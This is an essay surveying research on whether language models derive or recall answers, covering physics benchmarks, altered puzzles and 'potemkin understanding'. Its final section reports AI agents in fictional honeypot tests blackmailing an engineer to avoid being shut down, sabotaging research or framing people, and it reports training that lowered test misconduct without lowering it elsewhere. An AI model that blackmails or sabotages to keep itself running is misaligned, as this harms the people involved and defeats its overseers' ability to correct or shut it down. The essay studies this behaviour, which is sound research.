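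A model that has memorized ½gt² could also make a mistake in the series and still finish with the right formula. Asking for the correction term −gkt³/(6m) as well would be a better test, because few texts contain it.

In *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.6 to derive the central charge c, a number used to classify certain quantum theories, for a pair of fields with an adjustable parameter λ. The last expression in its derivation simplifies to c = 2 for every λ. The model then referred to "careful sign tracking" and gave c = −12λ² + 12λ − 2, which is correct but doesn't follow from what it had written. In the known special case λ = ½, the fields are an ordinary pair of free fermions with c = 1, which matches the final formula but not the written expression.

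### Known cases as checks

*Sensemaking of physics equations* (2026) explains that a special case is a useful check only if one knows the answer without using the formula. For a block on a frictionless slope, putting 27° into the formula for acceleration produces a number that only a measurement could confirm. At 0° the block should stay put, and at 90° it should fall freely. These cases rule out g cos θ, but g sin²θ passes both and is still wrong, so such checks can refute a formula but cannot prove it.

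According to *Can Theoretical Physics Research Benefit from Language Agents?* (2025), models of that time could analyse a special case when told to, but seldom proposed a helpful one without prompting. *CMPhysBench* (2025) recommended building checks of limits, units and conservation laws into how models produce derivations. *Do VLMs Reason Like Engineers?* (2026) uses similar checks for grading. A language model reads each finished solution and deducts heavily for impossible results, such as a heat engine more efficient than the Carnot limit allows.

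Newer models still overlook limiting cases. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) examined questions that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol kept getting wrong. On one question, the model accepted in all four attempts that a material was superconducting. But the question allowed the rate at which electrons hop between sites to be zero, in which case the material can't superconduct.

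A numerical check can also show that a model has applied a formula too broadly. In *Bethe Ansatz with a Large Language Model* (2026), a model sometimes extended equations for two quantum particles to any number of particles without checking that this was valid. When the results disagreed with numerical data, it identified the mistake and switched to a more general method without being told which one to use.

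### Scores in late 2026

Early benchmarks suggested that research-level derivation was far beyond language models. *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)* (2025) collected problems ranging from advanced undergraduate to research level. *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning* (2025) followed with 71 unpublished research challenges written by more than 50 physicists, along with 190 smaller tasks drawn from them. It reported a large gap between what models could do and what research requires.

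Much of the gap that remained in 2026 came from faulty grading. GPT-5.6 Sol's published score on CritPt was 32.3%. Ansari and colleagues had physicists check 56 of the challenges, work out their own solutions, and repair or drop faulty questions. The model scored 87.5% on the remaining 54. It scored 82.6% on the original 56 when graded against the physicists' solutions, so repairs to the wording explain little of the rise. Across six benchmarks, the physicists attributed only 19 of 308 apparent errors to the models. One automatic grader had rejected P/(3√6) because its answer key gave the equivalent √6P/18.

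Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* now lists a revised CritPt limited to a hard subset, so new scores cannot be compared with the old ones.

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 50 unpublished problems, each of which would take a world expert up to about a day. Many change a condition in a recently published calculation. The models could write and run programs, and the researchers tested them with and without web search.

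| Model | Correct with web search | Correct without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 98% | 92% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 92% | 92% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 68% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 54% | 50% |
| GLM 5.3 | 42% | 52% |

Each score comes from a single run, so small differences mean little. In several cases where Astra's answer differed from the expert's, the expert had made the mistake.

In one problem, models had to find the four-dimensional version of a published result about black holes in five-dimensional spacetime. When they had web search, Gemini and GLM used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged, treating a special case as the general law.

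The only problem that no model solved was to find a differential equation that produces a given curve. This requires reasoning from a case to a general law, the reverse of deriving a special case. But the intended answer also depends on a loose reading of the question, so this failure is weak evidence that induction is harder for the models.

Removing web search made little difference, so Chandra and colleagues infer that the models have memorised much of the physics literature. This makes it hard to tell how much of each solution the models worked out, though it doesn't rule out derivation, which has to start from something known.

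Liu and colleagues' benchmark, QFT-Bench, has 75 problems from quantum field theory, the framework behind particle physics. Twelve of the 39 models tested scored above 95%, and GPT-6.1 Sol solved all 75 problems. GPT-4o, from 2024, solved 57%. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that Astra scored 98% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems.

*PHYRD* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) contains 63 "Reproduce" problems, in which a model must derive a published result, and 43 "Discover" problems, in which it must derive a new consequence after a condition is changed and some of the original argument may fail. Without tools, GPT-5.6 Sol fully solved 68% of the first set and 74% of the second, while Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max fully solved 52% and 19%. The two sets contain different problems, so the comparison is rough, but the changed conditions were evidently much harder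 for Qwen3.7-Max than for GPT-5.6 Sol.

On Discover problems that the models answered both with and without algebra software and a search tool, the tools reduced calculation errors from 123 to 67 but left conceptual errors at about the same level.

### Right answers without a derivation

Most of these benchmarks grade only the final answer, so some solutions that derive nothing are marked correct. Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, looked for correct answers that relied on a shortcut, meaning a guess, a search or a remembered formula in place of the step that the problem was meant to test. Depending on the model, these made up 8.2 to 44.1% of correct answers. The true shares are probably higher, because the automatic judge found only 61% of the shortcuts that human experts had identified. In physics, 66% of the shortcuts found involved guessing the form of a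 formula and then fitting or checking it.

Ren and colleagues also told a model to avoid shortcuts and let it decline to answer. Its accuracy on a set of hard mathematics problems fell from 50.6% to 37.3%, while the share of answers that were both correct and properly derived fell only from 41.2% to 35.2%. More than half of the lost correct answers had therefore relied on shortcuts.

On QFT-Bench, the written steps failed to support 7.2% of correct answers on average. The rate was 20 to 40% for Meta's Llama models and close to zero for several of the strongest models. The average is lower than in the other study partly because Liu and colleagues asked only whether the steps supported the answer. In both studies, a language model judged the steps from the text alone, so neither study can show how the network arrived at its answer.

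A model can also derive a correct result and then change it to match a familiar formula. On QFT-Bench, Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, derived the right expression for a conserved charge but then multiplied it by a constant to match the usual textbook form. The question had already fixed the scale, so the final answer was wrong.

### Worked examples and a general recipe

*When a Language Model Learns to Derive Gravity* (Yanjiang, 2026) compares a model that derives equations for the early universe to a stonemason's apprentice who can copy a pattern without understanding the stone. Despite the title, the experiment involved no training. Hell and Thiele (2026) put instructions or worked examples in Claude Opus 4.6's prompt and connected the model to Maple, an algebra program, in *LLMs with in-context learning for Algorithmic Theoretical Physics*.

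Each of the nine problems starts from a general theory of gravity and a simple background, such as an expanding universe. The model must add small ripples to the background, expand the theory to second order in them, and find which ripples can move independently. Eight of the problems use a theory so new that nobody had published the answers.

| Material in the prompt | Problems solved (out of 9) |
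|---|---|
| Ten worked examples | 5 |
| Three representative examples | 5 |
| Three examples adapted to earlier mistakes | 7 |
| A general recipe without examples | 3 |

The model did worst when given only the general method. Without sample code, it never carried out a full calculation in Maple and often couldn't settle on an approach. These failures may explain the result more simply than the idea that the model follows examples better than rules. The seven successes should also be treated with some caution, because Hell and Thiele adapted the examples after seeing the model fail on the same nine problems.

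The researchers had expected the model to miss special solutions of the background equations, but it noticed most of them. It had more trouble with flat, empty spacetime, the simplest case, which is an expanding universe with an expansion rate of zero. Several problems were set in flat spacetime, but the model often assumed the universe was expanding. In one instance, it solved the flat case correctly but judged the result too trivial and moved on to curved spacetime. When the prompt explicitly defined "flat background", the model solved all three flat problems.

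The experiment ran each problem once, mostly with extended reasoning off. Newer models might do better; on QFT-Bench, Opus 4.6 scored 85% and Opus 5.5 scored 99%.

### What happens when a model learns to skip steps

Writing every step is slow, so developers would like models to learn from written steps and then do without them. Tsilivis and colleagues, who first posted their study in June 2026, tried this with small transformers and clock arithmetic. The task was to start from a number q₀ and add up to 25 more, one at a time:

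q(t + 1) = (q(t) + s(t + 1)) mod n

Here s(t + 1) is the next number to add. On a clock with 7 hours, starting at 0 and adding 3, 5 and 6 gives 3, then 1, then 0.

Transformers that saw only the final answers during training failed to learn the task. Those that learned to write every intermediate result nearly always succeeded, even on unfamiliar sequences whose totals tended to be higher or lower than in training. The researchers then gradually removed the written steps until the transformers wrote only the answer. Many still got more than 95% of familiar sequences right, but far fewer did so on unfamiliar ones. In two runs that the researchers show in detail, accuracy on unfamiliar sequences fell as they removed more steps.

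On a 7-hour clock, a model that writes out its steps needs to learn only 49 combinations of a current result and a number to add. An unfamiliar sequence then contains no new steps, as in Wei's million-digit additions.

A model that skips the steps has to handle many numbers together. Suppose it adds all 25 and then finds the remainder. The total can be anything from 0 to 150, but random numbers from 0 to 6 give an average total of 75, and nearly all totals lie between 45 and 105. The model would get almost no practice with totals outside that narrower range. Tsilivis and colleagues suspect a problem of this kind, in which the network has to compute remainders for several numbers at once and doesn't learn to do so reliably from random sequences.

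In the model that writes, the weights hold a rule for one step, and the rule for a whole sequence comes from applying that step repeatedly to the model's own text. When models were trained to skip the text, wide and shallow networks learned to skip steps more often than deep ones with equally many weights, and even a single layer was sometimes enough. This training therefore doesn't simply move the same procedure into the model's layers, because that should give deep networks an advantage.

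Models don't always lose accuracy on unfamiliar inputs. Tsilivis and colleagues prove that a simplified one-layer transformer can learn to tell correctly, for every possible input, whether a hidden set of bits contains an odd number of ones, first with written steps and then without them. However, they built the operation that distinguishes odd from even into the network, so training only had to find the relevant bits.

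These transformers were tiny and learned only one task, so large language models may not behave similarly. If they do, a model can give a wrong answer in a single pass even though its weights contain the rule for each step, so a correct written derivation doesn't show that the model can apply the general law without writing.

### Proofs that a computer has checked

In 2026, AI systems used written reasoning to derive results that no person had proved. Chandra and colleagues cite two that also have formal proofs, in which a program checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. A remembered conclusion with invented steps would fail this check.

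In September, OpenAI released a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations for a viscous fluid allow a smooth flow to break down in finite time. This settled one of the Millennium Prize problems.

The other concerns an infinite grid in which each link survives at random with probability p. Below a critical probability, the surviving links form only finite clusters, and above it there is an infinite one. According to the theorem, there is no infinite cluster exactly at the critical value, in any number of dimensions from two upwards. Mathematicians had proved this in two dimensions and in eleven or more, but not in three. Because the theorem is about a single value of p, knowing what happens on either side of that value isn't enough to prove it.

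No training text contained these proofs, so the models can't have recalled them whole. But formally checking a proof gives no information about the weights that produced it. A system can also make many attempts and keep the one that passes, so it can reach a theorem without having a general rule that would lead to it reliably. If each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, 5,000 independent attempts will produce a valid proof more than 99% of the time. The proofs also don't show whether the same model could apply the new theorem to an easy special case in a single pass, which researchers could test directly.

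Physics has no equally complete check, because a derivation can be logically sound and still start from an assumption that doesn't fit the situation. Ansari and colleagues gave several open problems in theoretical physics to the kind of AI agents that had worked on open mathematical conjectures. The agents made considerably less progress than in mathematics and fully solved none of the problems.

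## Telling derivation from recall with altered problems

A language model may solve a well-known puzzle by recalling its solution, just as it may recall a famous derivation. Researchers test for this by altering the puzzle so that the usual solution is no longer correct. A model that works out its answers should still solve the altered puzzle, especially if the change makes it easier. A model that relies on recall is likely to give the old solution, because most of the wording is unchanged.

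### Chameleons on an island

In one well-known puzzle, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. Whenever two chameleons of different colours meet, both turn into the third colour. Can all the chameleons end up the same colour?

Each meeting lowers two of the colour counts by 1 and raises the third by 2, so the difference between any two counts either stays the same or changes by 3. If all the chameleons became one colour, the other two counts would both be zero, and so would the difference between them. But the differences start at 2, 2 and 4, and steps of 3 can't bring any of them to zero, so the chameleons can never all become the same colour.

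This argument leads to a general rule: the chameleons can all become one colour exactly when two of the starting numbers differ by a multiple of 3. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (Malek, Ge and colleagues, 2025) made the puzzle trivial by changing 13 purple chameleons to 15. The numbers of purple and yellow chameleons are now equal, which is the special case where the difference is zero. A reader can see the answer without the rule, because the purple and yellow chameleons can pair off, which turns all 47 maroon.

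OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, correctly answered yes, but it used the argument for the original puzzle. It showed that this argument doesn't rule out an all-maroon island and concluded that one was possible, without explaining how the chameleons would all become maroon. Malek and colleagues treat such answers as a sign that the model had memorised the original. But o1's answer also looks like an incomplete derivation of the special case from the general method, so a needlessly complicated answer is weaker evidence of recall than a wrong one.

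### Failing the easier version

Malek and colleagues wrote trivial versions, which they call "unpuzzles", of 97 well-known puzzles and gave ten models both the originals and the unpuzzles. They also moved 64 of the unpuzzles to a new setting while keeping the logic the same. In one, for example, chameleons became football fans who switch teams. If a model solves a trivial puzzle in the new setting but not in the familiar one, the logic can't have been too hard for it.

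| Model | Original (97 puzzles) | Trivial (97) | Original (64 puzzles) | Trivial (64) | Trivial, new setting (64) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.3% | 19.6% | 58% | 33% | 52% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.3% | 48.5% | 67% | 55% | 63% |
| o1 | 86.7% | 59.8% | 77% | 50% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 87.6% | 59.8% | 80% | 67% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.8% | 62.9% | 72% | 55% | 66% |
| o3 | 87.6% | 74.2% | 73% | 75% | 80% |

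All ten models did worse on the 97 trivial puzzles than on the originals. On the smaller set, a new setting raised the scores of all nine models tested, by 5 to 19 percentage points. GPT-4o scored 25 points lower on the trivial puzzles than on the originals, and the new setting recovered 19 of those points, so familiar wording seems to explain most of its difficulty. For o1, the new setting recovered only 9 of 27 points. Recall may also explain some of o1's remaining gap, because it could have raised o1's score on the originals above what o1 can work out. The smallest gains are weak evidence on their own, since each puzzle is worth about 1.6 points.

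The models' written solutions provide more direct evidence. Malek and colleagues found assumptions or steps from the original puzzle in 76 of GPT-4o's 97 solutions to trivial puzzles. In 31 of those 76, GPT-4o gave a wrong answer and reproduced the original solution almost exactly. For o1, the numbers were 38 and 22.

A single new setting might be easier for reasons unrelated to memory. *Beyond Memorization* (2026) reduces this problem by using seven stories for the same logic puzzles about what people know of one another's knowledge. Three are classics found in many textbooks, and four are new.

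### Riddles without a trick

*PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven models on 25 classic puzzles and 149 altered versions with different correct answers. The best models were nearly perfect on the original puzzles. On the altered ones, o3 got 59.7% right, Gemini 2.5 Pro 58.4% and GPT-4o 29.5%. Written reasoning helped, since o3 solved 48 altered puzzles that GPT-4o got wrong, while GPT-4o solved only 3 that o3 got wrong.

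These scores are meaningful only if each altered puzzle has a clear answer. In a familiar riddle, a dog crosses a river without a bridge and stays dry because the river is frozen. One altered version takes place on a hot, rainy day and describes the dog as crossing "without getting a single fur wet". The heat rules out ice, but the intended answer, that the dog is bald, is hardly obvious. To address this general problem, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues rewrote 43 of the more open-ended puzzles to narrow the possible answers. In this case, they asked whether a frozen river or a bald dog was more likely.

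*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) instead removed the trick from 30 riddles. In one original riddle, two fathers and two sons catch three fish and get one each, which is possible because they are a grandfather, a father and a son. In the altered version they catch four fish, so there can be four people. The researchers gave each riddle to nine models ten times and also tested 100 people. They asked the models for one definite answer and a one-sentence explanation, with extended reasoning off.

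On average, the models got 84.9% of the original riddles right but only 50.7% of the altered ones, while people got 50.5% of the originals and 80.5% of the altered ones right. Of the models' wrong answers to altered riddles, 90.8% involved looking for a trick that wasn't there.

To measure memorisation, Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of every original riddle and asked it to continue word for word. The second column of the table gives the share of riddles that each model completed almost exactly.

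| Model | Riddles completed from memory | Accuracy on originals | Accuracy on altered riddles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43% | 97.7% | 34.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43% | 96.0% | 86.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30% | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 94.3% | 47.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 74.8% | 57.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10% | 73.4% | 50.4% |

The more closely a model could reproduce a riddle from memory, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. An increase of one standard deviation in this closeness multiplied the odds of a right answer by 1.43 on the original and by 0.76 on the altered version. A factor of 0.76 would lower a 50% chance of solving the altered riddle to about 43%.

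That effect is modest, and a model can recall a problem without being misled by it. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro completed the same number of riddles from memory, but Gemini solved 86% of the altered riddles and Claude 35%. Gemini could evidently recall the originals and still account for the changes.

The comparison with people is less fair than it looks because Fascendini and colleagues excluded answers from participants who already knew a riddle. The remaining participants had no memorized solution that could mislead them. A closer comparison would use people who know the original riddles by heart.

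### How many sisters does Alice's brother have?

Altered problems can also test whether a model applies one rule to every case. *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2026) uses the "Alice in Wonderland" problem. Alice has N brothers and M sisters. How many sisters does Alice's brother have? The answer is M + 1, because Alice is his sister too.

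A model that has this rule should do equally well whatever the numbers are. But GPT-4 was right almost every time with one pair of numbers and almost never with another. It averaged 48% over four pairs, compared with 59% for GPT-4o and 51% for Claude 3 Opus. Most other models of that generation scored below 40%, and several never answered correctly.

To check whether the models lacked some basic skill, Nezhurina and colleagues kept the sentence about Alice and changed only the question:

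- How many brothers does Alice's sister have? (N)
- How many siblings does Alice have? (N + M)
- How many girls are there in total? (M + 1)

Models that had almost always failed the original question did well on these questions, and the large swings in accuracy when the numbers changed mostly disappeared. The models could therefore read the numbers, add them, understand family relationships and count Alice as a girl. The third question has the same answer as the original. But the models couldn't reliably take the brother's point of view and include Alice among his sisters.

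The early reasoning models did better, but many were still inconsistent. On a version of the problem about friends instead of siblings, DeepSeek-R1 scored 59%. A smaller model trained on a DeepSeek model's reasoning scored 0.3%, although it solved 94% of MATH-500, a set of much harder competition problems. OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini averaged above 70% on three versions of the problem, and their scores varied much less when the numbers in it changed.

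### When the test is in the training data

Altered problems lose their value once they have been online long enough to enter training data. This is called contamination, and it affects any published test. Nezhurina and colleagues released the original Alice problem in May 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out in June, answered it almost perfectly, even with Bob in place of Alice. But it did badly on an unpublished version with both Alice and Bob.

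The researchers suspect that the original problem had leaked into Claude's training data. To see what a leak would do, they fine-tuned the small open model Llama 3.1 8B on examples of the original problem. Its accuracy on that problem rose from near zero to near 100% for most of the numbers tested, but it still did badly on the version with both Alice and Bob. This shows that a leak could produce the same pattern, but not that one did so in Claude. One month is also a short time for a problem to reach a model's training data.

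Another way to detect recall is to delete information that a problem needs. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) does this with 53 puzzles from the UK Linguistics Olympiad, in which contestants work out the rules of an unfamiliar language from translated examples. After the deletions, three leading models sometimes gave answers that could not be derived from the remaining examples. The models may have memorised the published solutions or relied on patterns from better-known languages, and the study does not distinguish between these explanations.

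Newly written puzzles avoid stored solutions. In *The Token Games* (2026), models invent puzzles for one another. GPT-5.4 solved 98.9% of the puzzles it received, compared with 20.8% for GPT-4o. New puzzles can still resemble old ones, but better recall is unlikely to explain such a large improvement. Yet GPT-5.4 solved 43.3% of the altered riddles. The two tests differ in puzzle type and conditions, but together they suggest that a model can be good at working out answers and still be misled by familiar wording.

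Some of these failures have largely disappeared. For o3, the gap between original and trivial puzzles had closed on the set of 64 but was still 13 points on all 97. OpenAI's reasoning models had mostly overcome the Alice problems by early 2025, unless contamination explains their scores. In the riddle study, only Gemini 3.1 Pro came close to closing the gap.

The riddle results for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 show that the problem persisted into 2026, at least without extended reasoning. Their successors Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 66.1% and 74.8%, respectively, on 255 human-written puzzles from *Puzzling-Bench* (2026), including 56 from after the training cutoff. Those puzzles are not altered versions of famous ones, so the scores don't measure how often a remembered solution leads a model to a wrong answer.

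### Correct definitions, wrong examples

A model can also recall a general rule and then misapply it. Mancoridis and colleagues found that models often failed to produce examples of concepts they had defined correctly, and they call this "potemkin understanding".

Mancoridis and colleagues start from how exams work. People misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. For example, someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will make the same mistake in every haiku. A few well-chosen questions can therefore rule out every common misunderstanding, and the paper calls the smallest such set a keystone. It defines an interpretation of a concept as a function f that sorts every possible example into valid and invalid, and f\* is the correct interpretation. A model has potemkin understanding if it answers the keystone questions correctly but its f differs from f\* on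 some other example.

In the main test, the keystone was a definition. GPT-4o, for example, correctly stated that any two sides of a triangle must together be longer than the third. It was then asked for a possible third side of a triangle with sides of 7 and 2. Substituting those lengths into the rule shows that the third side must be longer than 5 and shorter than 9, but GPT-4o gave a length that didn't work.

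The potemkin rate is the share of questions that a model gets wrong about concepts it has defined correctly. The overall rate was 0.40 both for producing examples and for editing them, for instance by completing a partly hidden haiku. The rate for judging whether something was an example was 0.55, but the researchers doubled the error rate on those questions so that guessing, which would be right half the time, would count as 1. The models got about 28% of those questions wrong.

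Mancoridis and colleagues tested whether models had a consistent but mistaken idea of a concept by asking each model for an example and later asking it whether that example was valid. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time, and o3-mini about 1%. A consistent misunderstanding would not produce such contradictions, so GPT-4o's problem was at least partly inconsistency.

In another test, models wrote new questions about a concept, answered them and graded the answers. Claude Sonnet 4 asked how two people are related if one's father's grandfather and the other's mother's grandfather were brothers. It correctly answered that they are third cousins, but then marked this answer wrong. Across nine other models, the grade was wrong or inconsistent about 31% of the time.

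The blog post *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper* disputes the assumption behind the keystones, pointing out that students also memorise definitions they can't apply. It criticises the lack of a human comparison and the test items on psychological biases, which came from 40 posts in a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. It also objects that doubling makes the error rates look worse. This objection is fair for the figure of 0.55, but the post also wrongly halves the rates for producing and editing examples, which Mancoridis and colleagues had not doubled.

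Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated some of these objections. They argue that people who understood the concepts would not make the mistakes the paper describes, and they tried a stricter keystone that required up to four correct judgements as well as a definition. The share of cases in which a model then got all ten further judgements right rose from 19% with the definition alone to 40% with four extra judgements. But getting all ten right is a demanding standard, since a model that is right 91% of the time would manage it only about 39% of the time.

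The most serious weakness is the lack of a human comparison, because the argument depends on a claim about people. The results show that these models often failed to apply rules they could state, but not that people fail less often or differently. Even the critical post accepts the results as some evidence that the models generalise poorly.

### Did the model assume a misprint?

A model may give the old answer to an altered puzzle because it treats the change as a typing error. If nine out of ten people who typed "15 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons" had meant to copy the original puzzle and got a number wrong, most of them would want the original solution.

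Fascendini and colleagues consider a similar objection, that looking for a trick is reasonable because questions worded like riddles nearly always have one. They reply that the models still fail to check whether the question needs a trick, whatever we call this behaviour. This is a good reply if the aim is to measure reliability. But when testing for derivation, it matters whether a model failed to notice the change or noticed it and guessed that it was a mistake, because in the second case the model might have been able to derive the right answer.

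Much of the evidence that models recall answers to altered puzzles is also consistent with their treating the alteration as a misprint and answering the original puzzle. Moving a puzzle to a new setting removes the remembered solution, but it also removes any reason to treat the change as a misprint. Likewise, a model that has learned a riddle well has more to recall, but also more reason to treat a changed version as a copying error.

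Instructions can help show whether models fail on altered puzzles because they make assumptions about what the user meant. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues told five open models not to use outside knowledge or make assumptions about missing information. Accuracy on the altered puzzles rose by 4.7 to 10.1 points, but even the best of the five, Qwen 2.5, reached only 56.4%. Such assumptions may therefore explain some of the errors, but probably not most. However, these were small models and may not have followed the instructions well. A better test would be to tell a leading model that the wording is exact and ask it to list any differences from the familiar puzzle before answering.

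Errors on the Alice problems are harder to explain by saying that the model treated the numbers as a misprint, because these problems have no standard pair of numbers.

Some altered riddles are also odd questions. In one, a cowboy arrives on Sunday, stays one night and leaves on Monday, and the question is how this is possible. The question implies that something needs explaining, which makes it more reasonable to look for a trick. *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well or better* (2026) re-examined an earlier comparison of people and language models on simple statements. It argues that the comparison overestimated people and underestimated the models, and that both people and weaker models had particular trouble when a question invited an inference beyond its literal meaning.

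A wrong answer need not mean that the model lacks the required structure. GPT-4o solved 33% of the trivial puzzles in their familiar wording and 52% in a new setting, so it could handle the logic of at least some puzzles it had failed in the familiar wording. Claude Opus 4.6 can surely work out that four people can have one fish each, so its low score on altered riddles probably reflects a poor choice of method more than an inability to carry out the right one. Researchers need unfamiliar wording to test whether a model has a rule at all, and familiar wording to test whether it still uses the rule when a remembered answer is available.

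## From general principles to conduct in new situations

Principles of conduct are general structures too. A rule against using private information to pressure people applies to a manager, a landlord or an AI agent with access to a company's email, and nobody could list every situation it covers. Developers teach language models such principles in training, then rely on the models to act well in situations that did not appear in training.

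It is harder to check whether a model has acted rightly than whether it has calculated the period of an orbit correctly, because two principles can conflict, and people who accept the same principle may disagree about what it requires. Researchers therefore focus on actions that almost everyone would condemn, such as blackmail, and count how often a model takes them.

### Examples or reasons

One way to teach a model good conduct is to fine-tune it on many examples, but several rules can fit the same examples, just as both formulas for kinetic energy fit the bowling balls. Suppose that in every example an AI agent finds a way to sabotage a rival system and declines to use it. The agent could be following a rule against harming rival systems, a rule against sabotage, or a rule against pursuing any goal by harmful means. Only the last rule also forbids blackmailing an engineer.

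Developers can also teach the principle itself and the reasons for it. The reasons show which features of a situation matter. If sabotage is wrong because it deceives the people in charge, hiding a mistake from them is wrong too, even when no rival system is involved.

These strategies lead to different predictions. A model that has learned only from examples should behave worse as situations become less like those examples, unless it happens to have learned the general rule. A model that applies a principle should behave well wherever the principle holds, however unfamiliar the situation, and should change its behaviour when the reason for it no longer applies. But a model may learn to state a principle without acting on it, and fine-tuning on universal statements about facts did little to help models with unseen instances.

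OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) gives a practical reason for organising the company's public description of desired model behaviour around a few underlying values. As models take more consequential actions, they need good judgement in situations their instructions don't explicitly address.

### Training close to the test

In 2025, Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. In one scenario, an AI agent has the goal of serving American interests. It reads a company's emails and learns that an employee named Kyle is about to wipe it and is having an affair.

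*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of preventing such behaviour. It used three tests, in which an agent could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The paper calls these tests honeypots because each offers the agent a tempting but unethical way to reach its goal. Most experiments used Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Haiku 4.5, or the base models Anthropic trained them from. Initial training for both models ended before Anthropic published the blackmail scenarios, so the data for that training could not have included accounts of them.

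The researchers first fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 invented scenarios that resembled the tests. In every scenario, the agent declined the unethical option. Misconduct on the three tests fell only from 22% to 15% on average.

The researchers then changed how they produced the agent's responses. They added instructions to the prompt of the model writing the responses, then deleted those instructions before training. The most effective instructions were to acknowledge uncertainty, act openly within established rules, and object to unjust rules but leave the final decision to people. The resulting responses contained more reasoning about ethics, and training on them reduced misconduct to about 3%.

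| Data used to fine-tune Sonnet 4 | Size (tokens) | Average misconduct on the three tests |
|---|---|---|
| No additional data | 0 | 22% |
| Scenarios like the tests, ordinary responses | 30 million | 15% |
| Scenarios like the tests, more ethical reasoning | About 30 million | About 3% |
| The same method with more data | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

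Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons in the training data matter more than the actions. Their most direct evidence is the comparison between 15% and 3%, since the agent declined the unethical option in both sets of data. But the improved data also showed the model what to do instead, so better reasons for refusing were not the only difference. In a published sample of the ordinary responses, an agent that inspects boat propellers refuses to sabotage a competitor because this would compromise its integrity. In a sample of the improved responses, an agent refuses to falsify records and also plans to document the problem and raise it through the proper channels.

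Kutasov and colleagues found that training on scenarios like the tests reduced misconduct in the tests but not in separate automated audits, which cover a wider range of behaviour. Anthropic had used such scenarios to train Claude Sonnet 4.5, which almost never resorted to blackmail in the tests. In situations far from its training data, however, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on such scenarios. The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment. It still illustrates a practical danger, because Sonnet 4.5's low blackmail rate was a poor guide to its conduct elsewhere.

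### Advice on other people's dilemmas

In the most efficient data in the table, a user described an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice. Usually, breaking a norm or avoiding oversight would serve a reasonable goal. None of the examples put an AI agent in a difficult situation.

In one example, a security specialist for a power grid wants faster automatic responses to cyberattacks. Staff must approve any response that affects more than 10% of the network, and the specialist asks whether to raise this threshold to 20 or 25%. The model declines to choose a number, because the decision belongs to people who know the grid and are responsible for it. It suggests automating only minor, easily reversed measures and asks whether the approval process could be made faster.

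With 3 million tokens of such conversations, Sonnet 4 did as well on the honeypots as it had with 85 million tokens of scenarios that resembled them. It also had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour among the models compared in an older version of the researchers' automated audit. The study's introduction reports no remaining misconduct on the honeypots, but its detailed results imply a rate of about 1%.

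Advice about ethical dilemmas greatly reduced misconduct only when a model had revised it to match Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how its models should think, behave and weigh competing goals. A model first wrote a response guided by part of the constitution. Another copy then reread the conversation alongside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote the response to match it more closely. When the researchers left out this rewriting, misconduct was 19%, almost as high as without any of the advice. Leaving out an earlier step that improved the users' questions raised misconduct only to 2%, a change within the margin of error.

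This is good evidence that the content of the advice mattered, not just its topic or format. But rewriting can change the recommended action, the explanation and the tone at once. An experiment could isolate the effect of the explanation by keeping every recommendation the same and removing the reasons from half the responses, or replacing them with irrelevant text of the same length.

The advice was much closer to the tests in its ethical content than in its form. In training the user faced the dilemma, whereas in the tests the model faced it and could act with software tools, so the tests were clearly out of distribution in form. But both involved a worthwhile goal and an improper way to reach it, and the researchers had started by describing the behaviour that worried them and asking a model for relevant principles.

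Even so, the model had to transfer something from other people's choices to its own. After this training, one response to the blackmail scenario discussed five options. It rejected blackmail because doing so would use private information to coerce someone and put the agent's survival above proper conduct. It accepted the shutdown because the company's leaders had approved it. The written reasoning derives a decision in a particular case from general principles. As with physics problems, though, the written steps may not have produced the answer.

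### Describing a character

A more demanding test of derivation is to describe how a model should behave and then see what it does in a situation the description doesn't mention. Kutasov and colleagues did this with invented blog posts, academic papers, podcast transcripts and other ordinary texts about Claude's constitution. They tested behavior in honeypot scenarios, which the constitution doesn't directly discuss.

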